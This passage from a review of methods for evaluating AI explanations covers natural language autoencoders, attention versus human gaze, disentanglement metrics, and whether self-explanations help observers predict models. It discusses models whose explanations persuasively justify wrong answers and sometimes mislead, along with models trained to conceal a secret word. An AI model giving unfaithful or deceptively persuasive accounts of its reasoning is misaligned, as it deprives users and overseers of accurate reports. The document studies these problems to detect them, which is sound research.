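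### Training for accuracy and tests with known answers

The most direct way to address these criticisms is to reward accuracy as well as reconstruction. Bazzani and Mossing did this with NLAs for Qwen3-8B in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026). Mossing also co-wrote the original Anthropic paper. After 500 steps of ordinary training, they added 50 steps in which Claude Opus 4.8 scored the accuracy of each description against the text so far and several possible continuations. The share of accurate claims rose substantially. The NLA became worse at detecting concepts that the researchers had added to the activations, but showed no other meaningful decline.

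Rewarding accuracy from the beginning worked less well, because the descriptions became vague. One passage was about a Korean-language event whose winner would receive Cornell gift cards. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola. The NLA trained for accuracy throughout described only an academic event involving Korean language or culture, probably at a university. Vague descriptions are less likely to be wrong but also less informative, so evaluations should report the share of true claims alongside a measure of how specific they are. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a separate attempt with Qwen 3.6-27B, also reports more truthful descriptions after adding a reward for accuracy, but it only checked for exact matches with the text.

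Accuracy training does not fully answer Šekrst and Geld. Bazzani and Mossing told the judge that claims it could not check, including those about the model's inner state, should "earn nothing and cost nothing". The training therefore makes an NLA more reliable about the text but does not directly correct its claims about what the model is doing. Accuracy about the text may carry over to those claims, but this needs to be tested separately.

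Bazzani and Mossing built several tests with known answers. In one, Qwen had to identify a blogger's age group, a book's period or an essayist's native language. It was more accurate when it was given the NLA's descriptions than when it was given the original text, for almost all 32 ways of asking. Because the verbaliser receives only the activation, this shows that the activation contains useful information that Qwen does not report when asked. As with a probe, it does not show that Qwen uses the information.

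Other tests used 20 versions of Qwen that researchers had trained to conceal a particular word, which a judge tried to guess from the NLA's descriptions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) instead gave an NLA the difference between the activations of such a model and those of the original, and recovered the secret word for most of the models they tried. A guess at a secret word is easy to check, but a description can reveal the word just by naming a topic, without showing how the model uses it.

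The results give another reason to distrust reconstruction scores. Scores on every test that Bazzani and Mossing tracked improved during the first 100 steps of training. After that, descriptions became worse at revealing how Qwen solved mathematics problems and when a book was written, even though reconstruction kept improving. Someone who chose the NLA with the best reconstruction would therefore have got worse descriptions for those purposes than an earlier version gave.

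Their test that came closest to checking what an activation does resembled Denamganaï's. They gave Qwen a multiple-choice question with a misleading hint, and a judge used the NLA's description to decide whether the hint had caused the wrong answer. Performance stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of their changes to the training method helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise, citing a study in which activation-reading tools did not help predict the effects of changing a prompt. Denamganaï's probe is evidence against this, since it detected the hint's effect in the activations of two other models. The experiments differ too much to settle the question for Qwen3-8B, but training a probe on the same multiple-choice questions would be a straightforward way to test it.

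## How well an explanation matches what people expect

Designers can also build a network to explain itself, so that nobody has to interpret its activations afterwards. Gilpin and colleagues suggest judging these systems by how well their explanations match people's expectations. An attention map should highlight what a person would look at, a disentangled representation should separate the variables a person would use to describe the data, and a generated sentence should resemble the reason a person would give. A system's explanations can meet these expectations and still be wrong about what the system does.

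### Attention maps and human attention

Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, studied networks that answer questions about photographs. To find out where people look, they showed participants a blurred photograph and a question, such as "How many players are visible in the image?" They asked participants to sharpen the parts that mattered by rubbing them with the mouse.

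Das and colleagues tried three versions of the task and compared them by asking a second group of people to answer the same questions from the partly sharpened photographs. The second group got 75.2% right when the first group did not know the answer, because the first group sometimes stopped sharpening too early, for instance after finding two players out of three. Accuracy was 78.7% when the first group knew the answer but saw only the blurred photograph at the start, close to the 80.0% that people got right with untouched photographs. It was 71.2% when the first group could also see the original photograph, perhaps because it is hard to imagine what someone without it would need. They used the best version to collect maps for nearly 60,000 pairs of questions and photographs.

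To compare a human map with a network's attention, the researchers reduced both to a 14 by 14 grid, ranked the 196 cells by attention, and correlated the two rankings. They also compared people's maps with each other, which gives a ceiling for the networks' scores.

| Compared with human maps | Rank correlation | After removing centre-heavy human maps |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's map | 0.623 | not reported |
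| Model of where people look with no question to answer | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Blob in the centre of the picture | 0.458 | 0 or lower, by construction |
| Best attention map from a question-answering network | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Attention map from a less accurate network | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Random map | 0.000 | not reported |

A blob in the middle of every picture matched the human maps better than either network did, even though it contains no information about the picture or the question. Das and colleagues then removed the human maps that correlated positively with the blob. On the remaining maps, the best network did better than the model that ignores the question, but its correlation with the human maps was still close to zero.

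They also suggest that more accurate networks agree more with people. The evidence for this is weak, because one of the three attention maps from the more accurate of the two networks scored 0.246, slightly below the less accurate network's 0.249.

A later eye-tracking study shows how much the apparent match between networks and people depends on the measure. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze of 49 students looking at 200 photographs. Some students described the scene, and others said what a person in it was paying attention to. The best of the four captioning networks they trained reached 89% of the human ceiling on both tasks, compared with about 42% for the best network in the 2016 study. But its correlations with people, 0.243 and 0.222, were lower than the 0.264 from 2016. The percentage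 was higher because the ceiling was so low. Two people's gaze maps had an average correlation of only about 0.27 on one task and 0.25 on the other.

The same network spread its attention almost evenly over 195 of the 196 patches in each picture, while people concentrated on the equivalent of about 18 to 26. A rank correlation does not measure this difference because it uses only the ranking of the patches by attention. Blurring the maps also raised every network's score, as it did in the remove-and-retrain tests of salience maps.

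A fixed map of where participants looked in the other photographs reached 94% of the ceiling for descriptions, more than any of the four networks. After Christian and colleagues corrected for people's tendency to look at the centre, the best network's scores on the two tasks fell to 68% and 54%. Molmo, a much larger open model, still scored 78% and 89%, which is better evidence that its attention depends on the picture in the way that people's does. However, for each task the researchers had chosen the one of Molmo's 784 attention heads that best matched people. They checked the match on other photographs, so it is not luck, but they did not test whether the chosen head affects the captions.

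Human maps also have problems. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* (2025) points out that participants add noise to Das's maps when they sharpen irrelevant regions. Instructions also affect where people look. In examples from *HumanVQA* (2026), people who saw the picture before the question looked all over it, while those who saw the question first concentrated on the relevant regions, so a network could match one group and not the other.

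Disagreement with people may also be a correct finding about the network. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) searched for the image regions that most affect a model's answer when removed or restored, instead of using attention weights. For two LLaVA models, which are open models that answer questions about images, these regions had correlations of about −0.20 with Das's human maps. The search gave better deletion and insertion scores than the other methods tested, as expected, since it optimises for them. If the models do use those regions, a map that looked more human would be less accurate. *GLIMPSE* (2025) nevertheless scores a new explanation method by its agreement with Das's maps, so the method can score well by matching where people look even if the model uses other regions.

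### The dispute over attention

Comparisons with people do not show whether attention explains a network's decisions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on networks that read text word by word and then weight the words by attention. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the attention weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

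Attention did not consistently agree with gradients about which words mattered, and changing it did not consistently change the prediction. For film reviews, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.37. In one negative review, the network attended mostly to "waste". When the researchers shifted attention to other words, mainly "was", the prediction hardly changed. A likely reason is that the network's activations for each word already contain information about its neighbours, so attending to "was" can still pass on something about "waste". In a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.65.

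Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights by hand, separately for each review, instead of taking them from a trained network. They also argued that an explanation can be good without being the only one. Some of the tasks were also poor tests because they did not need attention. On one set of news articles, forcing the network to weight all words equally lowered its F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960.

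They then built a fairer test by training new networks to make the same predictions as the originals while attending to different words. This worked, though the attention could not be changed as much as Jain and Wallace had changed it by hand. On film reviews, one such network had substantially different attention but a similar F1 score (0.906, against 0.902 for the original). The original weights were still more informative in another experiment, which supplied attention weights to a simple network that saw each word without its context. That network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a network trained to attend differently.

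The last experiment shows that attention picks out useful words, but not that the original network used them in that way, since a good list of keywords would also help the simple network. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that their results should make researchers cautious about treating attention as the one faithful account. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants faithful importance scores would use attention, when salience methods exist for that purpose.

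One answer is that attention is cheap, because the network computes it anyway. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, found a way to use it for language models, which have many attention heads. They score each piece of the input as

score = θ₁*a*₁ + θ₂*a*₂ + … + θₙ*a*ₙ

where *a*ₕ is the attention that head *h* pays to that piece while the model writes its response, and θₕ is how much to rely on that head. To learn the θs, they remove random pieces of text from a set of training examples and measure how the probability of the response changes. After that, scoring a new response requires no removals.

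Attention heads differ greatly in what they attend to. When a model had to find a kicker's shortest field goal in a match report, one head attended to the three distances in the report, while two others attended to apparently unrelated text. Averaging all the heads gave quite inaccurate scores for some models, but the learned combination did about as well as methods that repeat the removal of text for every response. Attention can therefore be good evidence of what influenced a model, once interventions have shown which heads are reliable.

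Most of the evidence in the original dispute over whether attention can serve as an explanation came from small text classifiers, and *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested. Attention may also fail to satisfy users. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) reports experiments with people, using only tasks where attention correlated with the importance of the input, and still concludes that attention is unsuitable for increasing trust and reliance.

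### Disentangled representations and known variables

Researchers might test a disentangled representation by drawing thousands of shapes that vary independently in size and colour, then training a network to compress each picture into a few numbers and rebuild it from them. Beta-VAE, a popular method of this kind, also pushes the numbers to be independent of each other. If training succeeds, one number should change with size and another with colour.

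One common metric is the mutual information gap. Mutual information, *I*, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For each known variable *v*, the researcher finds the two dimensions of the representation that reveal the most about it, and calculates

gap = (*I*(best dimension; *v*) − *I*(second-best dimension; *v*)) / *H*(*v*)

where *H*(*v*) is the total uncertainty about *v*. The final score is the average gap over all the variables. It is 1 if each variable can be read exactly from one dimension and no other dimension reveals anything about it.

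Suppose size and colour each take the values 0 and 1 equally often, so that each has an uncertainty of 1 bit. If one dimension holds size and the other holds colour, both gaps are 1. If instead the first dimension holds size + colour and the second holds size − colour, both gaps are 0. A sum of 0 or 2 reveals the size, but a sum of 1 does not, so on average the first dimension gives half a bit of information about size. The second dimension also gives half a bit, and the same holds for colour. Yet the two dimensions together determine size and colour exactly. The metric tests whether the network keeps the variables in separate dimensions, so it can be 0 even when a linear probe would easily find both.

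Locatello and colleagues proved that a network cannot learn to do this from unlabelled data alone, without further assumptions about the data or the model. For example, two independent variables that follow the same bell curve form a round cloud of points when plotted against each other. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new variables that are also independent and follow the same bell curve, but each mixes both of the original variables. The pictures are the same in either case, so the network cannot determine from them which pair of axes the researcher had in mind. The theorem covers any number of independent variables greater than one.

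Despite this result, disentangling can still work if the network's design happens to favour the right axes or the researcher supplies some labels. But success on artificial shapes is weak evidence that the method will find meaningful variables in real photographs, where its design may not suit the data and nobody knows the true variables. Even in artificial data, the researcher chooses which variables count as correct. A researcher could describe an object's position by its horizontal and vertical coordinates or by its distance and angle from the centre, and a network that learned one description would score badly against the other.

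### Generated sentences

Gilpin and colleagues give two examples of networks that write explanations. Hendricks and colleagues' system names the species of a bird and writes a sentence to justify its answer. Park and colleagues' system answers questions about pictures, writes a justification, and highlights the part of the picture that supports it. According to Gilpin and colleagues, the second system's text and highlights, separately and together, scored well for user trust and quality.

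Measuring how closely the sentences resemble human-written ones is cheaper than asking people to judge them. Suppose a person wrote "this is a cardinal because it has a red crest and a black face". If the network writes the same sentence with "blue" instead of "red", 13 of its 14 words match, even though the reason is now false. If it writes "the bird's crimson tuft and dark mask identify it as a cardinal", only 4 of its 12 words match. More elaborate scores allow for synonyms, but they still compare the network's sentence with one by a person who was explaining how to recognise a cardinal and knew nothing about how the network does it.

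People also explain the same decision in different ways. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hate speech, where people's labels and reasons depend on their backgrounds and values. Comparing generated explanations with a single reference would penalise valid ones that differ from it.

Ratings avoid this problem but depend on who gives them. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that someone who knows little about dogs may approve of an explanation that highlights any dog-like features, even when the question was what makes this dog a bullmastiff. Similarly, Herrewijnen and colleagues note that technical vocabulary in a medical explanation may convince a patient, while a doctor notices that the reasoning is wrong. They recommend recording the raters' expertise and taking it into account.

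Knowing the raters' expertise matters more now that language models write the explanations. These models learn to write coherent, helpful text and tend to agree with the user, so their explanations usually sound reasonable. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, one by Palta and colleagues and one by Fan and colleagues, in which people often found a model's explanation persuasive even when its answer was wrong. Ajwani and colleagues (2025) call this "adversarial helpfulness".

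Researchers can also use language models as raters, which is much cheaper than paying people, but a model may share the weaknesses of the explanations it rates. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite research on self-preference, the tendency of language models to favour their own text. If the same model writes and rates the explanations, a high score may partly reflect this tendency. In the work on natural language autoencoders, a model checks whether a description fits a given text, so it can compare the two. A model that rates reasonableness has no such standard, so researchers would first need to show that its ratings agree with those of the intended users.

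### What a reasonable explanation can hide

When a network explains itself, a rating of the explanation depends on both the network's reasoning and its description of that reasoning. Gilpin and colleagues point out that this makes the rating ambiguous. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph "cardinal". It may have used the bird's red crest, a good reason, or a bird feeder in the background, a bad one. It may then describe either reason faithfully or unfaithfully.

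| What the network used | Description | Example | Likely rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red crest | Faithful | "It has a red crest" | High |
| Red crest | Unfaithful | "It has a black face" or "It is near a feeder" | High or low |
| Bird feeder | Faithful | "It is near a feeder" | Low |
| Bird feeder | Unfaithful | "It has a red crest" or "The sky is cloudy" | High or low |

People's ratings of an explanation cannot establish whether it describes the network's actual reason. A high rating rules out only a bad reason accurately reported, and a low rating rules out only a good reason accurately reported. If a network labels a bird and gives the explanation "It has a red crest", raters see the same sentence whether the label depended on the crest or on a feeder in the picture, so asking more people or better-informed ones does not help. Finding out requires covering the crest or the feeder and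 checking whether the label changes.

Little in the design of the systems that Gilpin and colleagues surveyed prevents them from making a bad reason sound good. Park's system, for example, chooses an answer and then uses it as an input to generate the explanation. The explanation therefore cannot have contributed to the decision, and the system can justify a wrong answer as easily as a right one.

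Ratings can also undervalue the most useful explanations. In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, one model wrongly answered "yellow" when asked a flower's colour. The map showed that it had focused on the pistil instead of the petals. A person rating the map for reasonableness would give it a low score, even though it shows what went wrong. In a sample of 100 questions, the models often focused on plausible regions but still failed on spatial relations and reasoning. One model counted objects well even though it often focused on implausible regions.

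### Persuasion and understanding

Gilpin and colleagues took their warning about persuasive systems from Herman's *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017). Herman calls an explanation descriptive if it is as faithful to the model as its format allows, and persuasive if it gives up some of that faithfulness to suit the user. People understand and trust models more when the models match their expectations. So users with a mistaken idea of how a model works will at some point rate an explanation more highly because it resembles their mistake.

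This can happen without anyone intending to mislead. Researchers publish the methods that users rate highest, and others imitate them. After several rounds, the field may have selected for features that please people without anyone knowing which features those are.

Herman suggests separating the two goals. A researcher would first fit the most faithful explanation possible, such as a decision tree 40 levels deep, and measure its fidelity without involving users. The researcher would simplify it only after that, perhaps by cutting everything below level 10. Anyone could then measure how much fidelity the cut removed.

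Herman's other proposal is to put the user's expectations into the objective explicitly, by adding a term

*C* × (user's expectation − explanation's prediction)²

summed over the inputs, where *C* runs from 0 to 1 and represents how strongly users trust their own judgement over the explanation. Suppose the bank's network gives a payment a fraud score of 0.9, but the customer expects 0.3. With *C* = 0, the best explanation reports 0.9. With *C* = 0.5, minimising the squared error against the network plus Herman's term gives 0.7. The explanation is now wrong by 0.2 in the direction that the customer prefers. An explicit *C* at least lets an auditor see the distortion and set it to zero, which is impossible when it enters unnoticed through ratings. As Herman acknowledges, measuring what users know and expect is expensive, and any influence that the researcher leaves out will remain hidden.

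Pinto and Paquette (2024) argue in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* that plausibility also matters, because a useful explanation has to be intelligible as well as faithful, and people cannot make sense of an explanation that conflicts with their intuitions. Their example is a model that classes a student as disengaged because the student did well on a problem. They add that a faithful but implausible explanation is evidence of a fault in the model, which may have learned from noise in its training data.

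The second claim seems right, but it is in tension with the first. A teacher who reads that the model penalises good work understands the explanation, and so knows that something is wrong with the model. Plausibility probably makes explanations easier to absorb, but it cannot be strictly necessary for understanding them. A developer who filtered out implausible explanations would throw away the ones that reveal faults.

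Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest a use for generated explanations that depends less on whether they describe the model's reasoning. A medical model could present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. The doctor can check a claim about a blood test against the patient's records without knowing how the model produced it. This works only for claims the user can check, and missing evidence could still mislead them.

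### Training for the expected reasons

Instead of waiting to see whether a network's reasons are acceptable, developers can try to control them during training. Gilpin and colleagues describe a method by Ross and colleagues for making networks "right for the right reasons". People mark the parts of each training input that should not matter, such as the pixels of the bird feeder. Training then minimises

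prediction error + λ × (sum of the squared gradients for the marked parts)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if tiny changes to the marked pixels have no effect on the output, so it pushes the network to find another way to recognise the bird.

A penalty on gradients acts on the network itself, whereas training a sentence generator on better explanations may change only the sentences. But the penalty covers only sensitivity to tiny changes in the input, so like a plain gradient map it can miss a bird feeder whose effect on the output has levelled off. Once developers have trained a network to have acceptable gradients, a gradient map is no longer independent evidence that the network's reasons are acceptable. They should test the network in another way, for example by adding feeders to photographs of other birds.

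Das and colleagues suggest that developers could use human attention maps to train networks. A network trained this way would score better on their comparison, but the basis for its predictions might not improve. Wiegreffe and Pinter greatly changed a network's attention without changing its predictions, so a developer might shift attention towards where people look with just as little effect on how the network makes its predictions.

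Ross's method can also help when nobody knows in advance which reasons are wrong. Developers train one network, then train another with a penalty for relying on the same inputs, so that it has to solve the problem differently. After several rounds, they have networks that may be similarly accurate but use different parts of the input, and a subject expert can choose among them.

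## Whether an explanation helps someone predict the network

Simulatability is how well an observer who has an explanation can predict the network's outputs. The observer's predictions can be checked against its actual outputs, whereas ratings of an explanation cannot show whether a classifier used the bird's crest or the bird feeder. Of the tests that involve people, simulatability comes closest to measuring completeness in Gilpin and colleagues' sense, which also concerns anticipating the network's behaviour.

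### Two kinds of prediction and how to score them

In forward prediction, the observer studies some inputs with the network's outputs and explanations, then predicts the network's outputs for new inputs. For the cardinal, the new input might be a photograph of a different bird. In counterfactual prediction, the observer sees one input with its output and explanation, then predicts the network's output for an edited version of that input, such as the cardinal photograph with the feeder removed. The counterfactual test is better for checking the reason given for a particular decision. If the network relied on the crest, removing the feeder should leave the label unchanged.

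Observers often predict correctly with no explanation at all, because they can recognise a cardinal and the network is usually right. Researchers therefore compare two conditions:

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide this by the largest gain that was possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

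Suppose observers correctly predict 70% of a network's outputs without explanations and 79% with them. The gain is 9 percentage points. Observers originally got 30% wrong, so the normalised gain is 9/30, which means the explanations removed 30% of the errors. If accuracy had risen from 90% to 99%, the gain would still be 9 points, but the explanations would have removed 90% of the errors. A negative normalised gain means observers did better without the explanations.

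A normalised gain of 1 may be impossible if the network's answers vary from run to run. If a network gives its usual answer 90% of the time, even an observer who knows every usual answer will be right only 90% of the time. With a baseline accuracy of 70%, the highest possible normalised gain is 20/30, or about 0.67.

### Experiments with people

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked participants to predict a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations. In the forward test, participants studied explanations of some inputs and then predicted outputs for others without explanations, so they could not find the answer in an explanation. Hase and Bansal also chose test inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them, which kept participants from scoring well just by solving the task correctly.

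Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation using more than 2,000 predictions and found few clear benefits. LIME raised accuracy by about 11 points on tabular data, but no method had a clear effect on text. A method based on similar examples helped with counterfactual predictions. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help them, which is further evidence against using ratings in place of this test.

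*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin et al., 2022) tested salience maps with 1,150 people. The maps helped people predict the outputs of a classifier that used the background to tell huskies from wolves, and of another that identified leaves. They did not help people predict when a classifier would make mistakes on ordinary photographs. A plausible reason is that a map shows which parts of an image affected the network's output, but not what the network detected there. If a network mistakes a dog's ear for a cat's, highlighting the ear may not explain the mistake.

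Two studies from 2026 show that the benefits can still be small. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4 would answer yes-or-no questions. The volunteers saw one question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question. For example, the first might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second whether it could outrun a sports car. In the second phase, the volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

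Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalised gain of about 5%. That is only 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. The volunteers' average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, perhaps because they had already thought about the questions.

Hong and Roth describe the improvement as consistent in their abstract, but it depended on the type of follow-up question. Accuracy rose by 6 points when the follow-up added background facts and fell by 2 when GPT-3.5 had written the follow-up. When the follow-up reversed an assumption in the original question, accuracy was 36% without explanations and 40% with them, both worse than guessing.

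The volunteers' written reasons help explain this. Explanations were useful when they contained a rule that applied to the follow-up, such as who qualifies for free school lunches. They could also distract volunteers with persuasive details that did not determine the model's answer. Hong and Roth give the example of a volunteer who read that mail carriers had been compared with more dangerous jobs and inferred that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger.

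In the other study, *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) asked 33 people to predict how image classifiers would label birds. Their own classifier processes each part of a bird separately, so the score it reports for a wing can depend only on the wing. The table compares its explanations with those of three other methods by the rank correlation between a part's reported importance and the effect of removing it, and by how often people predicted the classifier's decision.

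| Method | Agreement with effect of removing a part | Decisions people predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Tomczyk and colleagues' classifier | 0.94 | 51.5% |
| ProtoViT | 0.11 | 46.5% |
| Grad-CAM, a salience method | not reported | 38.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 0.34 | 33.3% |

The new classifier's explanations were far more faithful by the removal test, but people predicted its output correctly only slightly more often than ProtoViT's. The percentages appear to correspond to 51 and 46 correct predictions out of 99, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People also predicted ProtoViT's output correctly more often than PDiscoFormer's, although PDiscoFormer's part scores were more faithful. Tomczyk and colleagues describe the experiment as a pilot, and their results include no condition without explanations, so readers cannot tell how much the explanations helped and how much some classifiers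 were easier to predict anyway.

Success at prediction may not carry over to real work either. Buçinca and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, compared people who predicted an AI system's decisions about the fat content of meals with people who used the system to make their own decisions. Results on the first task did not predict results on the second. One possible reason is that someone who expects the AI to make a certain mistake gets full marks for predicting it, but will make a worse decision unless they also recognise it as a mistake.

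### Language models in place of people

Experiments with people are expensive, so many researchers now use language models in place of human participants. For instance, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a second model to predict the first one's outputs, and uses the second model's score to approximate how useful the explanations would be to people. This approximation relies on earlier studies in which such scores correlated with people's results.

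Hong and Roth's study gives reason for caution about using language models in place of human volunteers. Language models that did the same kind of prediction task improved much more than people when they received explanations, by about 15 points for the stronger of two models and 31 for the weaker. The models could decline to guess, so some of this improvement may have come from answering more often. On the questions that people also answered, the model's prediction matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

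A language model can also predict well without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) re-examined ConSim, a test that some of them had helped develop. In ConSim, a language model predicts the outputs of a text classifier, such as one that guesses people's professions from their biographies. The classifier is wrong on half of the test examples, so a language model that always gives the true label scores 0.5.

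Poché and colleagues' observers scored above 0.7 on several datasets when given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, without seeing any of the classifier's predictions. If examples the classifier gets right and wrong count equally, an observer that matches it on every correct example must also match it on 40% of its mistakes to reach 0.7, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. The observer and classifier may make the same mistakes because both misread the same ambiguous texts, or because some of the labels treated as correct were wrong.

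Explanations improved these scores only slightly, and their content often seemed not to matter. One method described the concept behind "dentist" with words such as "professor" and "faculty", which counted against the label, while another used "dentistry" and "teeth", which counted for it. Yet both methods averaged 0.712 on a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons. Telling the observer to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score. Poché and colleagues suspect that observers mostly solve the classification task themselves, but they do not claim that observers ignore explanations completely.

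To prevent this, one version of ConSim replaces the names of the professions with labels such as "Class_0". The observer then has to work out what each label means from examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues showed that this creates a different problem. They tested an explanation that only names the predicted class, such as "surgeon" when the classifier predicts "Class_0". The observer learns what "Class_0" means but not why the classifier chose it for a particular biography. This explanation still outscored every real concept method they tested. Hiding the word "surgeon" in explanations would not fully solve the problem, because "scalpel" would also reveal the class.

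Poché and colleagues recommend including this label-revealing explanation as a baseline, testing observers on more of the classifier's mistakes, and choosing tasks that observers cannot easily solve from prior knowledge. Explanations made the clearest difference when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. The observers were models with at most 15 billion parameters, and they did not reason before answering. Larger models might be better at imitating a classifier when asked, but they would also be better at solving its task directly.

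An explanation can also improve an observer's predictions by helping it solve the task, without revealing anything specific to the model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found evidence of this. Three small open models answered a question about a passage, and the observer, GPT-5-mini, predicted their answers to another question about the same passage. The table gives the range of gains across the three models.

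| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in exactly correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 points |
| The sentence in the passage that most influenced the answer | 9.9 to 16.9 points |
| A justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 points |
| The most influential evidence, rewritten more fluently by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 points |
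| The most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 points |

Fluency did not help, and single words gave the observer too little context. The step-by-step reasoning looks best. Hong and Roth also used one model's reasoning to predict another's answers. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2. About three-quarters of the gain therefore came from information that would help predict other models too, such as the fact that the passage never mentions the subject of a question.

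Hong and Roth also trained a small model to imitate the answers, with and without explanations in its training data. The kinds of explanation that helped GPT-5-mini did not always help the trained model. The two tests agreed best for step-by-step reasoning, and their agreement was weak or negative for explanations based on influential words and sentences. A high score may therefore depend on whether the observer reads an explanation once or learns from many.

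### The positive case for self-explanations

Mayne and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that language models' explanations of themselves help observers predict the models. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, using tasks such as deciding whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. Each input described a real record in ordinary language. As the edited input, they used another real record that differed in at most two features, which avoids the impossible people that random edits can create. One dataset of moral dilemmas needed a different procedure.

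Five language models then acted as observers, trying to predict each answer to the second record with and without the explanation of the first. Across 7,000 pairs of records, explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models. The smallest normalised gain was 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B, where the observers' average accuracy rose from 65.7% to 69.5%. The largest was 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, where it rose from 70.4% to 81.2%. Larger Qwen models gave more useful explanations, but the leading companies' models showed no clear trend with size.

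Random variation in the models' answers explained only some of the remaining errors. For Qwen 3 32B, the normalised gain was 35.6%, while an observer that knew the model's most common answer to every question could have reached 77.8%.

To test whether any sensible explanation would work as well as the model's own, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised her short time at the company, while Sonnet gave several reasons, including her low salary and junior position. Five observers then predicted the model's answer for a second employee, who had more education and had been at the company longer. All five were correct with the model's own explanation and incorrect with the other model's.

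| Model family | Normalised gain with the model's own explanation | With another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanations helped predict its behavior more than other models' explanations did. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the advantage was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so most of the benefit did not depend on which model wrote the explanation.

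Some of this shared benefit probably came from correcting the observers' tendency to predict a change too often. When a model gave the same answer to both records, Qwen 3 32B as an observer wrongly expected a different answer 38.8% of the time without explanations and 20.4% of the time with them. An explanation that makes a decision sound firm could have this effect even if it gives the wrong reason. Stronger observers also had less to gain. Gemini 3 Flash improved by 4.8 points, to 84.2%, while Qwen 3 32B improved by 11.9 points, to 76.9%.

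Some failures also don't show up in the averages. On the dataset of moral dilemmas, the average normalised gain was only 6.0%, and for Gemma 3 12B it was −30.4%. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, though a reader who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would continue straight.

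Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. The share of such explanations ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B. The label is a little strong, because some of those observers would have been wrong without the explanation too.

Explanations were also less useful for records that differed more from the original. A reason for one decision may not cover a very different case, so a normalised gain is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers chose the edited inputs.

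### CHIVE and unexpected behaviour

The tasks in Mayne's study involve short lists of features that a model can easily mention. It is harder to explain why a model makes a strange mistake in an ordinary conversation. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE to collect such cases and find out experimentally what causes them. For the evaluation data, it works as follows:

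1. Give the model thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. Have Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behaviour in a single response.
3. Have Opus edit the prompt to test possible causes, usually in 10 to 15 experiments. Each edited prompt gets 30 new responses, and another model answers the yes-or-no question for each one.
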